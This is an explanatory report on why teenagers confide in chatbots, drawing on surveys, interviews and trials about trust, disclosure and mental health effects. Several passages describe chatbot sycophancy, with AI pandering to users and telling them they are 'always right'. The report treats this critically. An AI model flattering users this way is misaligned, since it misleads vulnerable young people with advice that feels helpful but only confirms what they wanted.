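| CNBC and Generation Lab, published August 2026 | 1,088 in the US, aged 18 to 34 | Trusting nine AI leaders to act responsibly | 65% to 81% distrust each |
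| Google, published November 2026 | Over 6,000 UK teenagers | Turning to parents about cyberbullying or privacy | Over 80% would |
| Childnet, November 2025 | 2,018 in the UK, aged 8 to 17 | Discussing with AI what they can't discuss with anyone else | 14% have |
| Gallup, published November 2026 | Over 16,000 in 16 countries, aged 15 to 22 | Friendship and AI companionship | 93% have a strong in-person friendship, 33% an AI companion |
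| Elon University, May 2026 | 1,163 US adults who use chatbots or similar tools | Following AI's recommendations | 73% do at least sometimes |

Most of these results are compatible, because the same nineteen-year-old could check dates with a chatbot, distrust Mark Zuckerberg, prefer a human doctor, and call home when someone threatens to post her photographs.

The figures for personal use are harder to reconcile. Gallup's 68% for advice is more than five times Pew's 12% for emotional support or advice. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since "advice" includes questions such as which laptop to buy, while "emotional support" makes people think of their private troubles. Gallup's respondents were also older, and in most of its 16 countries young people use AI more than in the United States. Only about 20% of young people in the US, Canada and the UK used AI daily, compared with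 almost 40% in Brazil. The 33% figure for using AI as a companion is therefore a poor guide to how many American or British teenagers do so. In Google's survey, 18% chatted to AI "as a friend".

Pollsters and respondents may not agree on what AI is. Within a year, British surveys put the share of young people who use it at 97% (Childnet), 87% (Public First, for England only) and 60% (Survation). The surveys cover different ages, and asking whether people have ever used AI gives a higher figure than asking whether they use it now, but that can hardly explain all of a 37-point gap. Sarah (2026), in *CAISE Notes — Issue #21*, a newsletter about young people and generative AI, raises the same problem with the Seldon and Bunting report, wondering whether the AI they want in schools is the same ChatGPT that legislators elsewhere are thinking of keeping from children. An eleven-year-old who takes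 "AI" to mean the summary above her search results and a student who takes it to mean a companion app with a name and a face could both tell Public First that they trust it over a human.

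## Why might a teenager speak more freely to a chatbot than to a person?

Young people who confide in chatbots tend to give the same few reasons: a chatbot won't judge them or gossip about them, it answers kindly at any hour, and they don't feel they are burdening anyone. Surveys and older experiments support much of this. Having nobody else to talk to seems to explain less than one might expect. A teenager could have most of these reasons and still trust people.

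### The reasons young people give

In spring 2026, the American youth mental health organisation Hopelab and Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving spoke with 30 people aged 14 to 22 about using chatbots for emotional support. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) groups their answers into six themes.

Some young people didn't want to burden their friends. One young adult used to tell a friend about trouble with a partner, but turned to a chatbot after the friend went through a break-up and found the subject too painful. Others wanted to avoid judgment. A teenage girl asked a chatbot about her body because "it's just me and a chatbot". A young woman who described herself as not very trusting would tell AI "literally anything", since it isn't a person who could use her business against her.

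The other four themes are about what the chatbot offers. It replies as if it understood, which mattered to a young Black woman whose white best friend couldn't relate to the racial slights she experienced. It replies immediately, while a friend might take two or three days. It seems neutral about quarrels, while friends tend to take your side. Its advice is also more detailed. A chatbot gave one boy several ways to calm down before a stressful soccer match, while his father just told him to focus on the game.

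These interviews can identify reasons, but they can't show how common each one is. Hopelab recruited 11 of the 30 participants because they already used AI for emotional support. The other 19 were high school students in focus groups. The researchers also deliberately included many LGBTQ+ young people and young people of colour. Some participants firmly opposed using AI for emotional support.

Surveys suggest that many teenagers start using AI companions for lighter reasons. Synnistry's *Why So Many Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support*, a blog post summarising survey figures, lists entertainment as the most common reason at 30%, followed by curiosity at 28%. Only 17% liked that the companions were always available.

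### Judgment, gossip and punishment

Werdmuller attributes the 48% to young people holding back around others because their peers censor them and they fear being judged. He says they think AI won't judge them.

The Knight research on adults aged 18 to 29 only partly supports this. Ipsos found that their top reason for holding back opinions was to keep their personal views private. About one in four cited fear of consequences such as being "canceled" (publicly shamed or shunned) around classmates, professors or colleagues. High school students may well be more afraid, since they face the same classmates every day. But if the share were similar among high school chatbot users, this fear could account for only about half of the 48%, even if everyone who had it felt freer with the chatbot.

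A teenager may want privacy without fearing punishment. For example, a boy may keep his views on abortion to himself at school just because he thinks they are none of his classmates' business. He could still enjoy arguing about the subject with a chatbot.

A survey by the Freedom Forum, an American foundation that promotes the First Amendment, found much more fear. According to NENPA, a New England newspaper association, 82% of Generation Z were afraid to speak freely, compared with 65% of all Americans. But the survey covered a broader range of fears, which included violence, job loss, and tension with family and friends, so someone who avoids discussing politics with relatives could be counted as afraid. People probably keep quiet much more often to avoid ordinary friction than to avoid public disgrace.

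Embarrassment is even more common, and children's use of chatbots fits this explanation well. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Thorn, a non-profit that works on children's safety online. The survey found that 31% had used AI to talk or get advice about romantic feelings or relationships, 26% had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health, and 30% had sought help from a chatbot after something scary or confusing. Thorn adds that some young people use chatbots to disclose what happened after a sexual interaction online, which is very hard to tell a parent.

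Sometimes a teenager may want to avoid a fuss. *What kids tell chatbots, but not you* (Etzioni, 2026) quotes Amira, a 15-year-old British girl, from research by the media regulator Ofcom. She said that if the side of her stomach really hurt, she would ask her AI whether it was anything serious. Asking her mother might lead to worried questions and a trip to the doctor, but she can ask a chatbot and then drop the subject.

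A teenager may ask a chatbot to avoid being judged by people and still trust people more than AI. In Common Sense Media's *What I Wish Adults Knew About How Teens Use AI*, a teenager writes that teens don't ask their parents about dating because parents are out of touch, and don't ask their peers "because they judge". They might ask a chatbot or social media instead, but they rely more on social media, where they can read about other people's experiences, "because we trust humans more".

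The larger Common Sense Media survey of AI companions mentioned earlier had similar results. Thirty-three percent of teenagers had discussed serious or important matters with AI instead of real people, although half distrusted its advice, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*.

Gossip is a separate worry from judgment, because a sympathetic friend can still repeat what you said. Comparing chatbots with school counsellors would help show which worry matters more. If a counsellor promised to keep their secrets, teenagers who mainly feared gossip should speak nearly as freely as they would to a chatbot, but the promise would make little difference to those who mainly feared judgment, because the counsellor would still know what they had said.

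### The survey that found AI "less risky"

In November, AccuTrain's *Teens Turn to AI Believing It's Less Risky than Opening up* (2026), an item in a newsletter for educators, pointed readers to an article in The 74, an education news site, about a new survey. AccuTrain's summary doesn't name the survey. It is probably the one in *Youth, AI, and the Relationships That Shape Them*, which the Rithm Project, a non-profit concerned with human connection in the age of AI, had published eight months earlier, in March.

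The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* describes that survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24, but doesn't give the percentage who consider AI less risky than people. Its clearest example of the risk comes from Alison Lee, one of the researchers. A high school student told her that nobody dances at prom anymore, because anyone who looks silly may end up in a video that the whole school sees. Lee thinks young people feel they don't have permission to be their unfiltered selves, so they turn to AI, which affirms them.

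The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they used AI.

| Main use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Rarely or never use it | 28% |
| Practical tool, for homework or research | 39% |
| Personal support, such as venting or advice on relationships | 18% |
| Companion-like use of AI characters | 15% |

About two-thirds therefore either avoided AI or used it mainly for practical tasks. This also suggests that many of the students in Knight's 48% may feel free talking to a chatbot without telling it anything intimate.

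Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that survey respondents were more likely to depend on AI if they felt like a burden to others, felt unable to be their real selves or felt they had no one to turn to. He said the number of friends they had, and even how lonely they felt, barely predicted dependence. One 24-year-old had gone back to AI after a break because people had grown tired of hearing him complain about the same thing.

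This motive is almost the opposite of the one in the headline. Someone who worries about wearing out his friends may trust them completely. He doubts his right to their time and goes to the chatbot partly for their sake. Emily Weinstein, who co-directs the Center for Digital Thriving, drew a similar conclusion from the Hopelab interviews. In MindSite News' *More Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support* (2026), she said that young people "aren't rejecting human connection" and that many are protecting it.

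But people who feel like a burden don't always turn to AI. A youth fellow who worked on the survey writes in The Rithm Project's *It's there when people aren't* that LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely than others to feel like a burden and to feel they had no one to turn to. Yet they had the lowest rates of nearly every risky use of AI that the survey measured, including dependence. About 34% of them avoided AI altogether because of their values, compared with 13.5% of other respondents.

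Lee also told The 74 that virtually every respondent had turned to AI after a particular crisis, such as a fight with a best friend. She presumably meant those who used it for support, since more than a quarter of the sample rarely or never used AI. Rajesh describes a more gradual path, in which AI helps with an essay, then with a text message, and eventually with a break-up. He said, "It just keeps feeling easier than the alternative." If he is right, some teenagers began confiding in a chatbot because they were already using it for homework, without ever deciding that it was a safer listener.

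### Always available and usually kind

Availability is the simplest explanation, but it is a reason to talk to a chatbot more often, not necessarily more freely. A teenager with a patient grandmother living down the hall might still not tell her about a pregnancy scare. Availability probably matters most at night. One of the young people Hopelab interviewed felt empty one evening, had nobody to talk to, and went to ChatGPT.

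A chatbot's constant availability may indirectly help a teenager speak freely. Someone who has to wait until another person has time may have to raise a problem at an awkward moment or plan the conversation in advance. With a chatbot, they can start while the feeling is fresh, stop halfway through and come back later. But one young adult told Hopelab that after getting used to this, they became irritated when friends didn't reply quickly.

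Kind replies are more closely connected to speaking freely, because people usually say more to someone who responds well. Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old from Arkansas quoted in TechSpot's *AI is the new best friend for many teens*, said that AI never gets bored with you, and that when you talk to it "you are always right". One young woman told Hopelab she was glad she hadn't told her best friend everything, because the friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke. She didn't feel she had to hide anything with AI.

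Even people who like having a chatbot agree with them know that some of the agreement is automatic. One teenage girl complained to Hopelab that AI panders to its users, and asked why anyone who got used to that would talk to somebody who might disagree. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy, and it makes a chatbot pleasant to confide in whether or not its advice is good.

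### Nobody else to tell

Some teenagers confide in chatbots because they have no better option. One of Hopelab's interviewees was estranged from their family and had few adults to ask for advice. Professional help is also scarce. The Washington Times (2026) reports that four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services.

*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the American research organisation RAND, found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional.

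The Washington Times notes that chatbot use was widespread among young people already in formal care, so cost and waiting lists can't fully explain why this group uses them. One young man in Hopelab's study even preferred chatbots to therapy because they responded as if they had been through the same thing.

The shortage of trusted people seems to matter for the heaviest users. The research company Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 and labelled 9% of young AI users "emotionally entangled superusers", according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. People who had been bullied, felt put down by their parents or had experienced violence at home were among the heaviest users, and a chatbot may well be the safest listener they have. Those who reported bullying were 3.6 times more likely to be in the entangled group, according to YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth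 Turn to AI for Mental Health*.

But they are a small group. Even if 9% of the high school students who use chatbots were similarly entangled, and all of them felt freer with the chatbot, they would make up less than a fifth of the 48%. Most of the others presumably have someone to talk to, since 93% of the young people in Gallup's international survey had at least one strong in-person friendship.

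The Rithm Project's data suggest that people with and without support can use AI in much the same way. The 18% who used it for personal support included two types, which the researchers called social processors and private processors. Most social processors always had someone to turn to in real life. Only 7% of private processors did, reports Fisher, in *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data*. The private processors were also more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more. Among the 15% who used AI characters, over half felt they had no one to turn to, according to Ruston (2026), in *Are Teens Choosing AI Over Human Connection?*

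As with the 48%, these correlations can't show which came first, the lack of support or the confiding in AI.

### Experiments on confiding in machines

People may not know why they confide in a machine, so their answers may be wrong when asked. Experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing about the listener and measuring what people disclose.

In *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, Charles Turner and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 boys and young men to answer sensitive questions either on a paper form or on a computer that played the questions through headphones. Reports of sex with other males and of injecting drugs were at least three times as common on the computer. The computer gave no sympathy or advice, so kind replies can't explain the difference.

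Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, tested the fear of being judged more directly. Adults had a health-screening interview with an animated character. The researchers told some that a computer was running the character and others that a human was. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and made less effort to give a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Everyone saw the same character, so the researchers could attribute these differences to what people believed was controlling it.

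The third experiment looked at what happens after people confide, while Lucas and colleagues studied how willing people are to confide, so the findings don't contradict each other. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people chat online with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. The researchers told some participants to talk about their feelings and others to stick to facts. Talking about feelings did people more good, and the benefit was the same whichever partner they thought they had.

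The experiments by Turner and by Lucas support the explanation that young people give most readily. Removing the human listener is enough to make people more open, even when the machine offers little or nothing in return. The experiments don't show that the effect is as large for a teenager choosing between a chatbot and a close friend, because the participants were dealing with researchers they didn't know.

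Current chatbots could make the effect stronger or weaker. They write their own fluent, sympathetic replies and can remember earlier conversations, which probably encourages people to say more. But in the 2014 experiment, people opened up because they believed nobody was there, and a chatbot that seems more like a person might lose some of that advantage. Hopelab's interviewees apparently get both benefits. One liked that ChatGPT replied as if it had been through the same thing, while others valued it because it isn't a person. The 2026 surveys and interviews can't show which benefit matters more, because participants weren't randomly assigned to different listeners.

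### Is it more like writing a diary?

Perhaps the 48% see a chatbot as a private place to write, rather than as a listener to compare with people. A girl who writes to a chatbot after school may be putting a feeling into words in private, as her mother did in a diary. If Ipsos had asked high school students in 1995 whether they felt freer writing in a diary than speaking to the people in their lives, many diarists would surely have said yes, but that wouldn't have meant they trusted diaries more than people.

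This reading fits research by the Knight Foundation, which groups chatbots with home as personal and private spaces and finds that young adults hold back opinions mainly to keep them private. A diary serves some of the same purposes as a chatbot. Clinicians have long known that teenagers need somewhere to try out who they are, and an expert quoted by the Child Mind Institute says that teens can explore identities with a bot that they might not feel safe exploring elsewhere. Some teens invent AI characters with elaborate backstories, which sounds more like writing fiction than confiding in a friend.

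The main objection to comparing a chatbot to a diary is that a diary doesn't reply. Three of the six reasons in Hopelab's study could also apply to a diary, which burdens nobody, doesn't judge and is available at any hour. But a diary can't make its owner feel understood, take a neutral view of a quarrel or suggest how to calm down before a match. People who want those things are treating the chatbot as some kind of listener or adviser. However, Hopelab asked about emotional support, where replies probably matter more than they do to someone trying out a political opinion.

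Both readings are probably true of different people. The social processors in the Rithm Project's survey look more like diarists, since they work through their feelings with AI but also have friends to talk to. Private processors use AI instead of people because they feel they can't talk to those around them about their problems. Across the whole survey, 53% said they set clear boundaries and use AI alongside human support.

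An experiment could show how much the replies matter. Researchers would ask teenagers to write about something bothering them, randomly assign each one to a private document, a chatbot, or what they believed was an anonymous stranger, and measure how much they disclosed. The same software would write the chatbot's and the stranger's replies to keep the comparison fair.

| If teenagers speak freely because... | They should disclose most to... |
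|---|---|
| nobody is listening | the document and the chatbot, about equally |
| nobody they know is listening | all three, about equally |
| the replies are good | the chatbot and the stranger |

The result in the top row would favour the diary reading. The result in the middle row would mean that teenagers fear consequences from people they know, and that AI is not special.

A few extra survey questions could show whether the 48% distrust people. Ipsos could ask all the chatbot users how much they trust their parents, closest friends and teachers. If the students who feel freer with a chatbot trusted those people as much as the other students did, that would strongly support the diary reading. If they trusted them much less, Werdmuller's headline would be more accurate than it looks, at least for those students. Ipsos could also ask whether they later told a person the same thing. Someone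 who drafts a confession to a chatbot and tells her sister the next day is using the chatbot to prepare for a conversation with a person.

### Students from poorer homes

If students from low-income backgrounds really are more likely to feel freer with a chatbot, as Werdmuller reports, the Rithm Project's survey offers some possible reasons. The 74 gives these figures for young people from low-income and high-income households:

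| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Feel lonely often or all the time | 21% | 6% |
| Feel like a burden to others | 57% | 42% |
| Feel a strong sense of belonging at school | 34% | 62% |

The second row is the most relevant because feeling like a burden was one of the best predictors of dependence on AI. A teenager who knows her mother is worried about the rent has a good reason not to give her more to worry about. If poorer students expect more trouble for saying the wrong thing, as the Knight results suggest, talking to a chatbot would seem freer by comparison, even if they felt no more at ease with it than richer students do.

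Yet The 74 also reports that poorer young people are "three times less likely" than their peers to use AI. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, because if 80% of their peers used AI, only about 27% of poorer young people would. The researchers may have found that poorer young people were three times as likely to be non-users, which is a much smaller difference in use. Either way, they seem to have more reasons to confide in AI but use it less.

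The two findings can both be true because the 48% covers only students who have used a chatbot. In the Rithm Project's survey, 45% of those who rarely or never used AI didn't know how to use it or weren't sure how it would help them, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*. The rest avoided it on principle or out of distrust. If many poorer students are in the unsure group, the poorer students who do use chatbots might be the ones with a stronger personal reason to try them, while richer students might take them up because everyone around them has. The share who feel freer with a chatbot would then be higher among poorer users, even if it were no higher among poorer students as a whole. This is conjecture, but Knight could check it by reporting the figure for all students in each income group as well as for users.

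Other explanations are plausible but also untested. Therapy costs money, while the basic versions of most chatbots are free. Parents who work evening shifts are not at home when their children want to talk. A teenager who shares a bedroom may have nowhere to make a phone call without being overheard, but can type to a chatbot there. Researchers could test this last explanation with a single survey question about whether students have a room where they can talk in private.

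## Does confiding in chatbots help or harm young people?

Young people who confide in chatbots have worse mental health, on average, than those who don't, but that may be why they turned to a chatbot. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and their results are mixed. Talking to a chatbot can ease loneliness for a while, and a chatbot built for therapy reduced depression over a month. But the heaviest users of an ordinary chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Most participants in these experiments were adults.

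### What the October surveys found

At the end of October 2026, NPR covered two new surveys of young Americans and reported that certain uses of chatbots were associated with worse mental health. That finding came from only one of the surveys, by the Jed Foundation (JED), a charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults.

The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026, and published a preview of the results in July 2026. Nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Nearly a third had asked it for advice about relationships or problems, and more than one in ten had talked to it for companionship. Students who used AI in any of these ways were more likely to have poor mental health, were lonelier, and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

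The preview gives the direction of these differences but not their size. If, for example, 22% of the students who confided in AI had poor mental health, compared with 20% of the others, a parent could reasonably ignore the difference. If the figures were 60% and 20%, confiding in AI would be a useful warning sign even if it did no harm.

"Using AI when stressed" also covers some ordinary behaviour. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts asks chatbots to help put her tasks in order when she is overwhelmed by them. Both might answer yes to a question about using AI in difficult moments, and so might a student who talks to a chatbot every night because she can't bear to be alone.

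The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in JED's own programmes, so they don't represent the whole country. Schools may join because their students are struggling or because they already take mental health seriously. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the sample size suggests. They also vary between accounts. In the preview, four in five students used some type of AI, while NPR reported that 90% had used a chatbot.

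Two weeks after JED released its final results, Langreo (2026) reported the same pattern in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, an article for Education Week, an American newspaper about schools. The article is probably based on JED's study, since the announcement of that study, The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), also singles out "certain uses of AI". If so, the article and the announcement should be counted as one piece of evidence.

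A British study does seem to provide separate support. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports on University of Bath research, which found that students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on the tools. The pattern is probably real, since it has appeared among schoolchildren in one country and university students in another, but what it means is much less clear.

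### Use, enjoyment and dependence

The other survey in NPR's article was Common Sense Media's census of media habits (2026), which covered a nationally representative group of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Its key findings are about use and enjoyment rather than mental health. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a summary by the charity's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, puts use at 36% among nine-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds.

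Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed AI "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. When asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT. The institute suggests that many children treat AI as a tool, like a word processor, or that teenagers have mixed feelings about using it.

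These results make it hard to believe that most young users are emotionally attached to a chatbot, but they can't rule out a smaller group who are. Enjoyment is also a poor measure of the value of confiding. A girl who spends an hour telling a friend about her parents' divorce may not enjoy it but still be very glad she did it.

In June, Common Sense Media published a separate census only about AI, and it did find signs of dependence. In *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, Gallagher (2026) reports that 20% of young users, and 42% of daily users, would find it hard to stay away from AI. The survey covered 1,204 children, of whom 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. So about 17% of all the children surveyed would find it hard, and more than half of them use AI daily. Among children who use AI less often, the share works out to about one in nine.

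Those daily users may miss the homework help rather than the company. A student who has written every essay with a chatbot for two years would find it hard to stop even if they weren't lonely.

### What young people say about the help they got

Users are mostly positive. In an American survey from early 2025, 92.7% of the 12- to 21-year-olds who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful, according to Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*. This appears to be the first of RAND's two surveys. Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* reports that it had 1,058 respondents. Only 13.1% of them had asked for such advice, so the 92.7% is based on about 140 people. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points, which still leaves a very large majority.

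But "somewhat helpful" is a low bar, and people are not always good judges of whether advice helped them. Low moods often lift on their own within a few days, so someone who consulted a chatbot at the worst point may give it the credit. Sycophantic advice can also feel helpful because it confirms what you already wanted to do.

The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that, in Surgo Health's survey of 13- to 24-year-olds, short-term relief after using AI was common but didn't consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one of several kinds of support.

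If people who use a chatbot instead of a therapist do worse, the chatbot may not be the cause. They may have had more serious problems, or families who couldn't pay for treatment, and might have done just as badly without it. Some also have unpleasant experiences with the software itself. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something the companion said or did.

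### Why surveys can't settle the direction

At least three things could explain why students who confide in AI have worse mental health. Distress may lead them to a chatbot, the chatbot may add to their distress, or something else, such as having no close friends, may cause both the distress and the confiding.

The first explanation follows partly from the wording of the question. Students can only have used AI when they were sad if they have been sad, so cheerful students are less likely to be counted. For the same reason, a survey would find worse mental health among teenagers who see a counsellor than among other teenagers, but this would not show that counsellors cause depression.

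JED's finding on suicidal thoughts also has a timing problem. The students reported their history, which may include events that chatbots couldn't have caused because they happened before the students first used one. Kayla Anderson, the psychologist who led the research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to it.

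The third explanation can account for a large difference even if chatbots have no effect. In a hypothetical school with 1,000 students, 200 are isolated. Half of the isolated students have poor mental health, compared with 15% of the others. These rates are the same whether or not the students confide in a chatbot, but isolated students are more likely to confide in one.

| | Confide in a chatbot | Of these, in poor mental health | Don't confide | Of these, in poor mental health |
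|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated (200) | 120 | 60 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Not isolated (800) | 160 | 24 (15%) | 640 | 96 (15%) |
| Whole school (1,000) | 280 | 84 (30%) | 720 | 136 (19%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would find that students who confide in chatbots are more than one and a half times as likely to have poor mental health as those who don't. Comparing isolated students only with each other would remove the difference. But researchers can only make such comparisons using things they have measured, and a questionnaire is unlikely to cover everything that makes a teenager unhappy.

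### Following the same people over time

Surveying the same students more than once helps researchers work out whether chatbot use or distress came first. If they measure both in September and again in March, they can check whether the heavier users in September had become more distressed by March than other students who started out equally distressed. They can also check whether the more distressed students in September had increased their chatbot use by March.

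In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues twice surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. The share who were dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys. Adolescents with more mental health problems at the start tended to become more dependent on AI later, but those who were more dependent at the start didn't go on to have more mental health problems. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting company helped explain the link, while wanting entertainment or practical help did not.

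That favours the view that distress comes first. But Huang and colleagues studied dependence on AI in general, not confiding in a chatbot, and chatbots have since become much better at warm, personal conversation. Two surveys several months apart could also miss an effect that fades too quickly or develops too slowly. For example, they would not detect that a conversation with a chatbot had left a boy feeling worse for three days between surveys.

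Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who wasn't involved in either October survey, told NPR that preliminary US data suggest the link between AI use and poor mental health might go both ways. Young people with worse mental health seek out AI for help, and using it may then aggravate their problems. Maheux and her colleagues are about to publish a study of middle schoolers in one state.

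Such a loop could start when a girl who has fallen out with her friends tells a chatbot about it every evening. This makes her feel better, so she puts off calling them. After a month, they have stopped inviting her out and she needs the chatbot more. But talking to the chatbot might instead give her the courage to apologise.

Researchers could look for such loops by asking teenagers about their mood every morning and their chatbot use every evening for several weeks. They could then compare each teenager's own days with one another, so anything that stays the same, such as family income or temperament, couldn't explain the result. A bad day at school could still affect both mood and chatbot use, and to rule that out, researchers would have to decide who uses the chatbot.

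### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups should be alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. A difference at the end is therefore probably due to the treatment.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports the best-known trial of everyday chatbot use. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a version with a neutral voice, and others to one with a more engaging voice. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that was hard to control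 or got in the way of other things.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more, showed more problematic use and socialised less. This result drew the most attention, but participants chose for themselves how long to spend beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to spend longer. On this point the trial is no better than a survey that follows people over time, and the direction of cause and effect is again uncertain.

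The comparison between topics was randomised and is the closest to a test of confiding. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, perhaps because talking about their own lives reminded them of what was missing. But they also tended to be less dependent on the chatbot, which counts against the idea that sharing private feelings with a machine makes people dependent on it. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence.

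The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with typing, but this advantage shrank among people who used them heavily.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Participants in the personal group talked about themselves because the researchers told them to, whereas a teenager who opens ChatGPT after a row with her father has her own reason to confide. She might benefit more, or be more easily drawn in.

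The adults also spent much less time with AI, averaging about five minutes a day. In Common Sense Media's October census, young people who had used AI the previous day spent about an hour of their free time with it.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This finding was exploratory, and it doesn't establish that trust causes dependence, because people weren't randomly assigned to trust the chatbot. But if trust does lead to dependence, a student who speaks freely to a chatbot but doubts much of what it says may be at less risk than one who believes it.

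### Trials that found a benefit

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report several studies of adults. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a week-long study, the companion reduced loneliness consistently. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect, which fits what young people told Hopelab about replies that sounded as if the chatbot understood.

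But a week is short, and loneliness that falls during a conversation may return when it ends. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot in Reducing Loneliness Over Time?*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a more lasting effect among first-term university students. For two weeks, the students messaged a randomly chosen fellow student, messaged a supportive chatbot, or wrote brief journal entries. Messaging a fellow student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot did no better than journaling.

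These two findings are compatible. A pleasant conversation with either a chatbot or a fellow student can lift someone's mood, but the student might also sit with them at lunch the next week. The result also fits the idea that some people use chatbots much as others use a diary.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from software made for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Michael Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College team trained on therapy conversations written for that purpose. The 210 participants were adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group, compared with less than 3 in the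 waiting-list group.

Part of that difference may have come from expecting to get better, since people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in if someone was in danger. Neither the training nor the supervision is typical of the chatbots that most teenagers use, so although the trial shows that a chatbot can help depressed people, it doesn't show that ChatGPT does.

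Surveys of young people rarely distinguish chatbots designed for therapy from those with many uses. RAND's more recent survey, of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, didn't, as Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) points out. That survey led the American Medical Association to call on Congress to act. Its figure of nearly one in five might have been good news if most of those young people had been using something like Therabot.

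### From adults to teenagers

The participants in an earlier trial were closer in age to high school students. Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile (2017) gave 70 people aged 18 to 28 either Woebot, a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot group had fewer symptoms of depression. But Woebot could only send replies that people had written in advance, so its conversations couldn't become strange or dangerous as a modern chatbot's can.

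Ginger Nicol and colleagues (2022) tried a version of Woebot with patients aged 13 to 17. Their trial had fewer than 20 participants because it was meant to test whether teenagers would use the chatbot and whether a larger trial was practical. The teenagers used it and found it acceptable. A trial that small can't give a useful estimate of how much a chatbot helps, and it would almost certainly miss a rare harm.

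In a larger experiment, Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 young people aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two versions of a chatbot's replies to an everyday social problem. In one version the chatbot talked like a devoted friend, while in the other it made clear that it wasn't human and kept to information. The adolescents more often preferred the friendly version and found it more trustworthy, although they thought both were about equally helpful. Those who preferred it had more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than the others.

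So the young people with the fewest good alternatives may be the most drawn to chatbots that act like friends. The study didn't test whether such a chatbot would do them good, because participants read its replies but never talked to it.

Applying the adult results to teenagers therefore involves guesswork. Most adults already know how to make up after a quarrel, but a 13-year-old is still learning, and a chatbot that never takes offence gives her no practice. An adult who spends an evening with a chatbot may lose very little, while a teenager who does so every evening could miss much of the time in which people make friends. On the other hand, the risk of withdrawal might be greater for an adult who lives alone and works from home. That adult could go a week without speaking to anyone, whereas teenagers see classmates every school day.

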